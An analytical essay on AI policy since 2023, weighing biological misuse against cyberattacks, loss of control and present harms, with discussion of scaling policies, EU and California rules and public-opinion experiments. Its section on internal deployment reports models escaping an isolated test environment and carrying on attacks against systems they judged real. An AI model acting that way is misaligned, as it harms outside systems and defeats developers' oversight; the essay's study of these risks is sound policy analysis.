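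Publishing the tests might help attackers or let developers train models to pass them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. It is less clear why the rules for taking part must also be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors and publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

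The government took its most forceful action without relying on the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

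That seems a fair description of these two releases, since a company that has just seen the government pull a competitor's product can hardly treat the next request as optional. It also makes the order difficult to judge. Officials reviewed powerful models before wide release, but they were already doing so before the framework existed, and the public cannot tell whether the framework has improved those reviews.

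### The case for keeping biology first

A company can often restore its files from backups after a cyberattack, and a developer can send the same fix to millions of computers within hours. Nobody can recall a virus that is spreading from person to person, and people die during the months it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine. Cyberattacks can also do permanent harm, such as the theft of secrets or the deaths of patients in an attacked hospital, but those losses would rarely approach the toll of a severe pandemic.

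Cyberattacks are frequent enough for governments to see which defences fail and adjust the rules. A catastrophic pandemic might happen only once, so governments have to take precautions beforehand rather than learn by trial and error. Companies can also insure against many ordinary losses or budget for them, but no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. In the worked example, the biological increase of $4 billion a year might therefore justify stricter precautions than the cyber increase of $5 billion.

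Even without new AI rules, companies had strong reasons to protect themselves from hackers, because break-ins cost them money, and a large industry already sold them protection. Few businesses can make money by preventing pandemics. Government attention was therefore likely to make more difference in biology, where private efforts were weaker.

These are good arguments for strict precautions against biological weapons even while the evidence is uncertain. They don't justify giving cyberattacks little attention, since governments can work on both, and many of the necessary measures, such as DNA screening and software patching, don't compete.

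### What the authors could have known

It would be unfair to blame anyone writing in 2023 for failing to predict Mythos. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models two years before it tested Mythos could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The NCSC, which had access to classified intelligence, also expected advanced uses to develop slowly. There was also a serious argument that AI might help defenders more than attackers, and Glasswing has since given it some support.

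In 2023 it was already known that hacking requires no laboratory, that language models could write code, and that many experienced hackers had money or secrets to gain. These facts made it likely that AI would increase cyberattacks before it enabled a biological attack. The experimental evidence on biology was no stronger than the evidence on hacking, since nobody had yet published a controlled comparison of language models with web search. Biology deserved first place because its worst case was so bad, and the proposals could have said so more clearly.

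The 2023 proposals could also have described the cyber danger in as much detail as the biological one. Anderljung and colleagues used biological examples for all four of their risk levels, although hacking competitions had long graded their tasks by difficulty and would have provided a scale for cyber examples. If governments had known more clearly which hacking skills would matter, they might have arranged early access for defenders well before Anthropic did in 2026.

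The 2023 proposals would have done better to rank the dangers separately by severity and by timing, with biology first for severity and cyberattacks first for timing. The 2026 order has the opposite weakness because it selects models by their hacking ability alone, although even freely downloadable models now outscore experts on tests of practical virology.

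## Did rules built around misuse push loss of control aside?

Loss of control still made it into company policy and law, but rules built around misuse shaped the protections that companies built first. By the end of 2025, the EU and California had written loss of control into their rules for frontier AI. Companies' main safeguards were still filters against dangerous requests and security for model weights, which protect much less against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

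Critics of the emphasis on misuse have made four different complaints:

- Attention and money went to the smaller danger.
- Uplift tests assume a human attacker, so they reveal little about what a model would do by itself.
- Filters and guarded weights don't help if the model inside the company is the problem.
- Weak evidence about biology made people doubt the wider case.

The evidence supports the second and third of these much better than the other two.

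### The quarrel over scaling policies

People who considered loss of control a grave danger soon disagreed about whether policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would help. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023.

Hubinger thought that evaluators could, with careful work, reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether it would try.

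His plan therefore started with early models, which would be too weak to take over from humans whatever their inclinations. Companies would only have to show that these models lacked the ability, and safety work in this period would deal mostly with misuse and theft. For stronger models, companies should openly leave a gap in their policies where the safety tests would go, and governments should turn the policies into law. If nobody had worked out how to fill the gap by the time a model might be capable of a takeover, companies would have to stop building more powerful ones.

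Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous capabilities evaluators measured first. He expected most of them to be highly correlated, so he thought it was fine to concentrate on the ones "most salient to policymakers". By this reasoning, an alignment researcher could accept a focus on weapons.

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in Europe, published the opposing case eleven days later in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023). He objected that Anthropic had labelled the risks of misalignment "speculative" and had explained in only about three lines why they were unlikely in the next generation of models. Anthropic had called a level 3 model "unlikely" to survive in the outside world or to get past simple security, and Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand.

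The difference between a 1-in-10 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of escape matters a lot once several companies are building such models. If ten models each had the same independent chance of escaping, the probability that at least one escaped would be about 65% in the first case and about 1% in the second.

Campos wanted companies to follow nuclear regulators by first setting an acceptable probability of disaster and then showing that their risk is below it. He informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction, and their answers ranged from above 1% to 5%. Later events can't easily test these estimates. Anthropic has applied its level 3 protections since May 2025, but even if the yearly risk were 5%, there would be about a 93% chance of eighteen months passing without extinction.

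Campos was at least as worried about misuse as about misalignment. Several of the probabilities he most wanted experts to estimate were about states stealing a model and people using it for weapons or cyberattacks. He complained that Anthropic had measured neither danger properly, not that one had crowded out the other.

Hubinger replied that the essay frustrated him because everyone already agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass later, and he expected many more opportunities to regulate as AI grew in economic importance. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of such policies, took a position between the two. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that good policies could reduce risk dramatically but were no substitute for regulation.

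Hubinger was right that other companies would follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen agreed to publish similar policies, and twelve had done so by the following March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But a reviewer who returned to his essay in early 2025 thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023, because companies seemed unlikely to pause on their own and the political climate made it doubtful that American law would force them to.

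His claim about correlated capabilities has held up better for tests than for protections. Biological risk did serve as an early warning, since it led Anthropic to apply level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before any of the company's models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. But those protections were designed against misuse and do little to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

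### Did attention go to the smaller danger?

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that grades AI companies on safety, called misuse through a company's own service relatively unimportant. He thought misalignment and the theft of model weights were much larger problems, and that companies were much less on track to solve them.

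He gave three reasons for ranking misuse low. Companies largely know how to block dangerous answers. They only need to ensure that their model adds nothing to what people can already get from open, stolen or poorly guarded ones. And he expected everyone to notice that misuse was serious before it became catastrophic, so companies could then stop offering their models widely.

That last reason is convincing for cyberattacks but much less so for biology, where the first successful attack could itself be the catastrophe.

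Others have made similar estimates. A commenter on Hubinger's essay doubted that a model posed much risk unless it could do most of the harm autonomously, and so did not think the misuse level important "except as setup". In a forum discussion titled *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?*, one contributor argued that AI-assisted biological weapons were not "anything like half the total risk", because few groups are sophisticated enough to build them and AI also speeds up defences. But the contributor attributed some of the remaining risk to people misusing much more powerful systems, so not all of it was loss of control.

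These are personal judgements, and nobody can measure the shares. Even if they are right, working on the larger risk may not reduce the total risk the most. Suppose misuse makes up 10% of the total risk and loss of control 90%. If a year's work could cut the risk from misuse by half but the risk from loss of control by only 2%, working on misuse would remove 5% of the total risk and working on control 1.8%. Stein-Perlman's view that misuse is much easier to prevent therefore partly supports working on it, although he could reply that companies have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

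The complaint also requires that loss of control received less attention *because* misuse received more. Stein-Perlman's August 2025 comparison of four companies suggests otherwise. All four had said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

| Company | Safeguards against biological misuse | Plans for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable outline and decent evidence | A promise to argue later that the risk is acceptable, and some good research |
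| OpenAI | Reasonable outline and decent evidence | Safeguards promised, but with an ambiguous trigger |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | A good plan in the abstract, without enough detail |
| xAI | Dubious claims | "Deeply confused", in his words |

The companies that had done the most about misuse had generally also done more about misalignment, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the two competed for the same staff and money. Perhaps some companies care more about safety of every kind, in which case the comparison can't rule out some competition within each company. But xAI's neglect of misalignment clearly wasn't caused by work on biological misuse.

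There is less evidence on funding, and it also gives the complaint little support. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote that concern about large-scale risks had led to more interest in alignment that year, and pointed to public funding programmes in the US and the UK. They also cited a poll in which 70% of Americans agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. So attention to loss of control, the more speculative danger, grew in the same year that biological weapons became the leading example. Spending figures for each danger would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

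Guest and colleagues added that work on misuse and work on loss of control overlap. A chatbot that follows its developer's intentions more closely is less likely to pursue a goal nobody wanted and more likely to refuse when a user asks for help with a weapon. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, that whether one AI can make another misbehave by sending it a message is in some sense the same technical problem as jailbreaking, in which the message usually comes from a human.

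But overlap doesn't guarantee equal benefits. Guest and colleagues also described a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but still too dangerous for society. Misuse filters could have this effect if they lead a company to release a model whose inclinations nobody understands. This resembles Wei Dai's argument about legible problems and has the same weakness, since it assumes the company would otherwise have waited.

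The American government is the most plausible example of misuse rules pushing loss of control aside, since neither its testing centre's instructions nor the 2026 order's criteria for selecting models mention loss of control. But the change of president explains more of this than the emphasis of 2023 does, because Biden's order had also covered tests of self-replication.

### What would a model do without an attacker?

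The result of an uplift trial depends on what the participants ask, whether they notice mistakes and how well they work with their hands. When novices in a laboratory do no better with a chatbot, the result is useful evidence about novices, but it is almost no help in predicting how the same model would behave with a long task, network access and nobody watching.

A model acting alone could also be more dangerous than a human attacker who uses it. The attacker has to know what to ask for, keep trying, and avoid triggering the filters. A misaligned system would do its own planning and could persist for months. A model that gives beginners little help might therefore still be hazardous.

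Tests related to weapons can still help assess the risk of loss of control. A model that lacks the ability to do something dangerous can't do it on its own initiative either, which is why Shevlane and colleagues wanted to judge dangerous capabilities on the assumption that a model might be misused or misaligned. For loss of control, the useful tests measure what the model itself can do, as hacking exercises do, rather than how much it improves a novice's performance.

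The main reply to this complaint is that regulators in 2023 had little else to use. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a published conversation, AI safety researchers Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt agreed that it was hard to judge a model's inclinations. Greenblatt thought the technology was very far from allowing this with confidence for powerful systems. Habryka added that even a good test might stop working once a company with billions of dollars at stake trained its models to pass it.

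The reply works for inclinations but not for autonomy. In the summer of 2023 ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4 before its release, published results for agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The results were reassuring about the models of the time. The tests also gave governments a working example of how to test for an ability closely tied to loss of control, several months before the Bletchley summit and before anyone had published a controlled trial of uplift in biology.

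Testing of autonomy continued after 2023. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks covering the steps a model would need to replicate, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best of the five models tested had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. The institute concluded that none of the five yet posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, partly because they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence of how fast models have progressed since 2023 than of what they can do today.

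Meanwhile, companies stopped using replication as a main threshold. OpenAI made it a research category, and Anthropic came to rely on a threshold for automating AI research. The change makes some sense, because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up every other danger. But a model could be an excellent researcher without being able to keep itself running outside the company, and neither ability shows what the model would choose to do.

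In 2023, Greenblatt gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of working out, within two years, both tests for level 4 models and some specific protections, provided no model had reached level 3 by then. Habryka roughly agreed. Anthropic did put a model under level 3 protections in that time, so the forecast doesn't strictly apply. Hubinger later wrote that Anthropic had clearly specified two level 4 thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, and had tested Claude Opus 4 against both. The protections against misalignment remained much vaguer. As of August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic promised only that, once its models could replace an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk.

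One company, OpenAI, did link a misuse threshold to protections against misalignment. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, and treats the release as an evasion of the rules. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog, so this is a critic's reading of the framework. The link made sense because a model that is good at breaking into computers is also better able to get around its developer's controls.

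Misuse may also have deserved priority because it would happen sooner. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that people will deliberately use AI for harm well before unintentional harm by AI systems becomes a concern. On this view, solving the problem of deliberate harm would almost certainly solve that of unintentional harm too.

The 2023 proposals were roughly right to put misuse before loss of control, but the two problems appeared only months apart. Anthropic reported the first large, mostly automated cyberattack in November 2025, and its own models were breaking into outside systems by April 2026. Preventing misuse also doesn't prevent loss of control, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still cause harm while carrying out an innocent one.

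### When the model inside the company is the problem

Companies use their newest models themselves, often for months before the public can. A filter on a public chatbot does not protect against a model that staff run without the filter. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and monitor what their models do inside the company.

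Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) made the same case at greater length. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found no apparent governance of the most advanced systems while companies used them only internally. It put loss of control first among the threats this lack of governance could create. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that internal use may be more dangerous because companies often run internal models with different settings, give them more access and use them for more sensitive work, such as building the next model.

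Some protections against misuse also help against loss of control. Security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights may also make it harder for the model to send them out, and Stein-Perlman accepted that certain security measures would protect against misbehaviour during internal use. But unlike a thief, a model used internally starts inside the company's network, sometimes with permission to change code.

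The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 tested this complaint. In both cases, the models were being evaluated rather than used by customers. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, while Anthropic's had an internet connection that had been left open by mistake.

In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But the three models, all told that they were in a simulation, behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

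- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the open internet and that its next step would then be a real attack, but argued itself back into believing in the simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

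Anthropic's description fits the cause of the incidents, since the models would have harmed nobody if the network had been closed. It fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after it had stopped believing that the target was simulated. Anthropic itself wrote that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. It also warned against reading much into a comparison of three uncontrolled cases, though the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better.

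The incidents support both sides of the argument about misuse rules. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, so protections built against human hackers can also stop a model that hacks without anyone intending it to. But Anthropic had left those safeguards off during the tests to measure everything the models could do. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. An uplift trial would not have revealed any of this, nor would better filters for customers have prevented it.

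### How loss of control entered the law

Biden's 2023 executive order gave loss of control one clause in its definition of a dangerous model. Two sets of rules from 2025 give it much more weight.

The European Commission published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also makes the same distinction as Hubinger did in 2023 between a model's capabilities and its tendencies. It directs companies to consider both, including any tendency to seek power or resist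 changes to the model's goals.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, goes further by treating even cyber risk largely as a matter of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a human hacker directs the model throughout doesn't appear to count.

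SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* is right that legal duties still apply mainly when a company releases a system, but SB 53 is an important exception.

However, the thresholds for reporting are high. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's three incidents probably met neither condition, since nobody was hurt and the company found no deliberate attempt to escape. A law can therefore mention loss of control but not require developers to report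 the early cases regulators would learn most from.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could look for both misuse and loss-of-control risks, but how far the accord addresses loss of control will depend heavily on those standards.

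The European Commission has had to apply its AI rules to real incidents sooner than it probably expected. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the first enforcement test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that reporting, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

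By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Whether the AI Act applies is in dispute, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

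If the exemption holds, European companies and regulators will have a rulebook that mentions loss of control but doesn't cover models inside companies, where it is most likely to appear first. The complaint about such models would then apply to the law as well. The emphasis on misuse helps explain this gap, since a rule written with malicious customers in mind naturally takes effect when a model reaches customers.

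### Did weak evidence on biology discredit the rest?

The last complaint is that safety researchers damaged their own credibility by emphasising biological risks before they had good experimental evidence. 1a3orn's check of the citations in 2023 came closest to documenting this. It found that several policy papers relied on the same uncontrolled classroom exercise. Many of the organisations involved also warned about loss of control, so readers who had caught them overstating biological risks had some reason to doubt those warnings too.

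There is little sign that loss of control was pushed aside on a large scale. In January 2024, studies by RAND and OpenAI found no clear benefit from AI in planning biological attacks. If those findings had discredited the wider case for concern about AI, loss of control should have lost ground over the next two years. Instead, sixteen companies made safety commitments in Seoul that May, and the EU and California later gave loss of control a larger place than Biden's executive order had. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in between, but he objected to how it selected models, not to the evidence on biology.

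The complaint may still be true of particular groups. Some open-source developers lost trust in safety researchers, and an official who came to doubt the biological argument could have quietly stopped listening to the other arguments. But the case for taking loss of control seriously no longer depends on the reputation of the people who made it in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their own accounts of models breaking into systems that nobody had told them to attack.

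## Were present harms sidelined, and did the warnings serve the leading companies?

Warnings about catastrophic AI sidelined present harms at the Bletchley summit, but there is little sign that they did so in American or European lawmaking in 2023. The warnings probably brought the leading companies attention and a hearing in government. They did not lead to the licensing system that critics expected to shut out competitors, and several of those companies opposed the best-known bill on catastrophic risk.

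Critics often make the two charges together, though either could be true alone. A sincere warning can use up time that a legislature would have spent addressing discrimination, and a company can exaggerate a danger for profit without affecting civil rights law.

### What the critics objected to

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, whose text appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), warned about loss of control, but it also asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

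The letter cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which called large language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The four rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

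They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also distrusted the institute's philosophy. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called it "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

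Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of tools already on sale. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggested that one concern might displace another because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

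Most of this criticism was about extinction and rogue machines, not biological weapons. Some critics ranked misuse above loss of control. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a "rogue human" with AI would be far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might, and to do it much earlier. So evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms bears only indirectly on the emphasis on biological weapons.

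### Who was invited to Bletchley

The complaint that present harms were being sidelined was strongest at the UK's summit. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that he had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and its British counterpart, the TUC, among the signatories. The signatories' examples of harm included algorithms that fire people, lenders that judge applicants by their postcode, and discredited methods of predicting crime.

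The TUC represents 5.5 million workers, and its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, said the government had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation. Computer Weekly also reported the complaint that the summit was a closed shop for big technology firms. The guest list did include two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The letter called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", which seems fair.

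The agenda was just as lopsided. Three of the four sessions on risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, while the fourth covered everything from elections and bias to inequality between countries. The UK government said it did not mean to minimise these wider harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That is a reasonable argument for putting pandemics first at an international meeting, but a poor one for leaving out unions, which have experience of how employers adopt new technology.

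On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She began with cyberattacks and biological weapons, then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, and announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

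British officials told Reuters that they welcomed more voices, though one added that they would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early" (RNZ, 2023). Harris's speech counts somewhat against the claim that present harms were sidelined, because a summit devoted to catastrophe gave her an unusually large audience when she spoke about them.

### What happened to laws and funding

Attention to future weapons did not drive present harms out of American policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had long sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. It gave the Department of Labor 180 days to publish principles for employers using AI, and the Attorney General a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing and predictive policing. Other instructions dealt with bias in hiring by federal contractors and in tenant screening.

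The order was less balanced in what it required of private companies. Developers of the largest models were newly required by law to report to the government, while the civil rights sections mostly asked agencies to issue guidance or enforce existing law. But for agencies' own use of AI, the White House budget office issued rules in March 2024 that gave them until that December to put safeguards on systems that affect people's rights or stop using them, with some exceptions.

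In the European Union, negotiators added duties for the most capable models without removing the AI Act's original rules on particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, by which time the duties for general-purpose models would have applied for over two years. The delay would have made people wrongly turned down for jobs wait longer for protection, though complaints from business and missing technical standards explain it better than fear of biological weapons does.

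Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, and these figures don't show what campaigners would have received that year without the pause letter.

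Newspaper opinion pieces offer another check on whether present harms were sidelined. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI that appeared in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Pieces about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks after ChatGPT came out, and no politician wrote about long-term risks. The sample is small, and Sweden may be unusual. One of the researchers also co-wrote an article in the sample arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, although a colleague classified it.

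The best evidence that present harms were sidelined comes from 2025, when the UK's testing institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks but stopped focusing on bias. Political change was probably the main cause, but the emphasis on weapons may have made bias easier to drop, because it gave officials a respectable definition of AI risk that left out discrimination.

### Do frightening headlines make people care less?

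In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

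In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The last column corrects for the many comparisons the researchers made.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
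|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The one decrease, in the second experiment, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third experiment repeated that question with more people, had each of them rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and found a slight increase. Judging from its uncorrected p-value of 0.45, the true effect plausibly lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction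 effect looks unlikely.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments than about individuals, because a participant can give two dangers ten out of ten, but a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose. Five headlines are also very different from months of news coverage, and these were about extinction, not biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly finds that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

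The argument also has a causal problem. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into separate claims, including that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk increased investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms.

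### Three versions of the self-interest charge

The crudest version of the charge is that warnings are advertising, because they suggest that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Bender still took a similar view of the industry in January 2026, when she said in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

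An essay in The Wire Science asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to focus on existential risk. It suggested that this focus required far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms AI was already causing others.

The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. He thought lobbyists were using the fear to argue for burdensome licences.

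In June, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued against licensing on grounds that did not depend on anyone's motives. They said that as training gets cheaper, a regulator would have to police ever more people and would eventually fail to contain dangerous models. Licensing would also leave fewer companies in the market, and if thousands of products ran on the same two or three models, one flaw could affect them all. They preferred to strengthen defences in the places attackers target, such as email systems and social media. This is a good argument against permanent licensing, but it has less force against a temporary delay that gives defenders time to prepare.

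*Politico* reported that autumn that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service to fund fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. By December *Politico* had also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year and had helped shape Biden's order.

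These ties deserved scrutiny. They show that people worried about catastrophic AI had access to officials, but not that the fellows served any company. A month later, RAND published its next well-known work on the subject, a study that found no benefit from chatbots in planning biological attacks, which is not the result a funder trying to spread alarm would have wanted.

### What the companies did

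If the leading companies were using the warnings to exclude competitors, they would press for strict rules in private as well as in public, support actual bills, and gain from the laws that passed.

OpenAI's record fits poorly with Ng's claim that leading companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. In 2022 it urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harms, as did Google and Meta. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. OpenAI seems to have praised regulation in general while resisting specific rules, which is a different kind of self-interest from the one Ng described.

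Anthropic's record is more consistent with its warnings. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed the milder SB 53. Both bills put their main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so they were poorly suited to holding back small competitors. However, Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires, so the bill would make others adopt those practices while requiring little change from Anthropic.

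Lobbying records provide limited evidence on whether the warnings served the leading companies. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but US disclosure forms list the amount and the subject, not the company's position.

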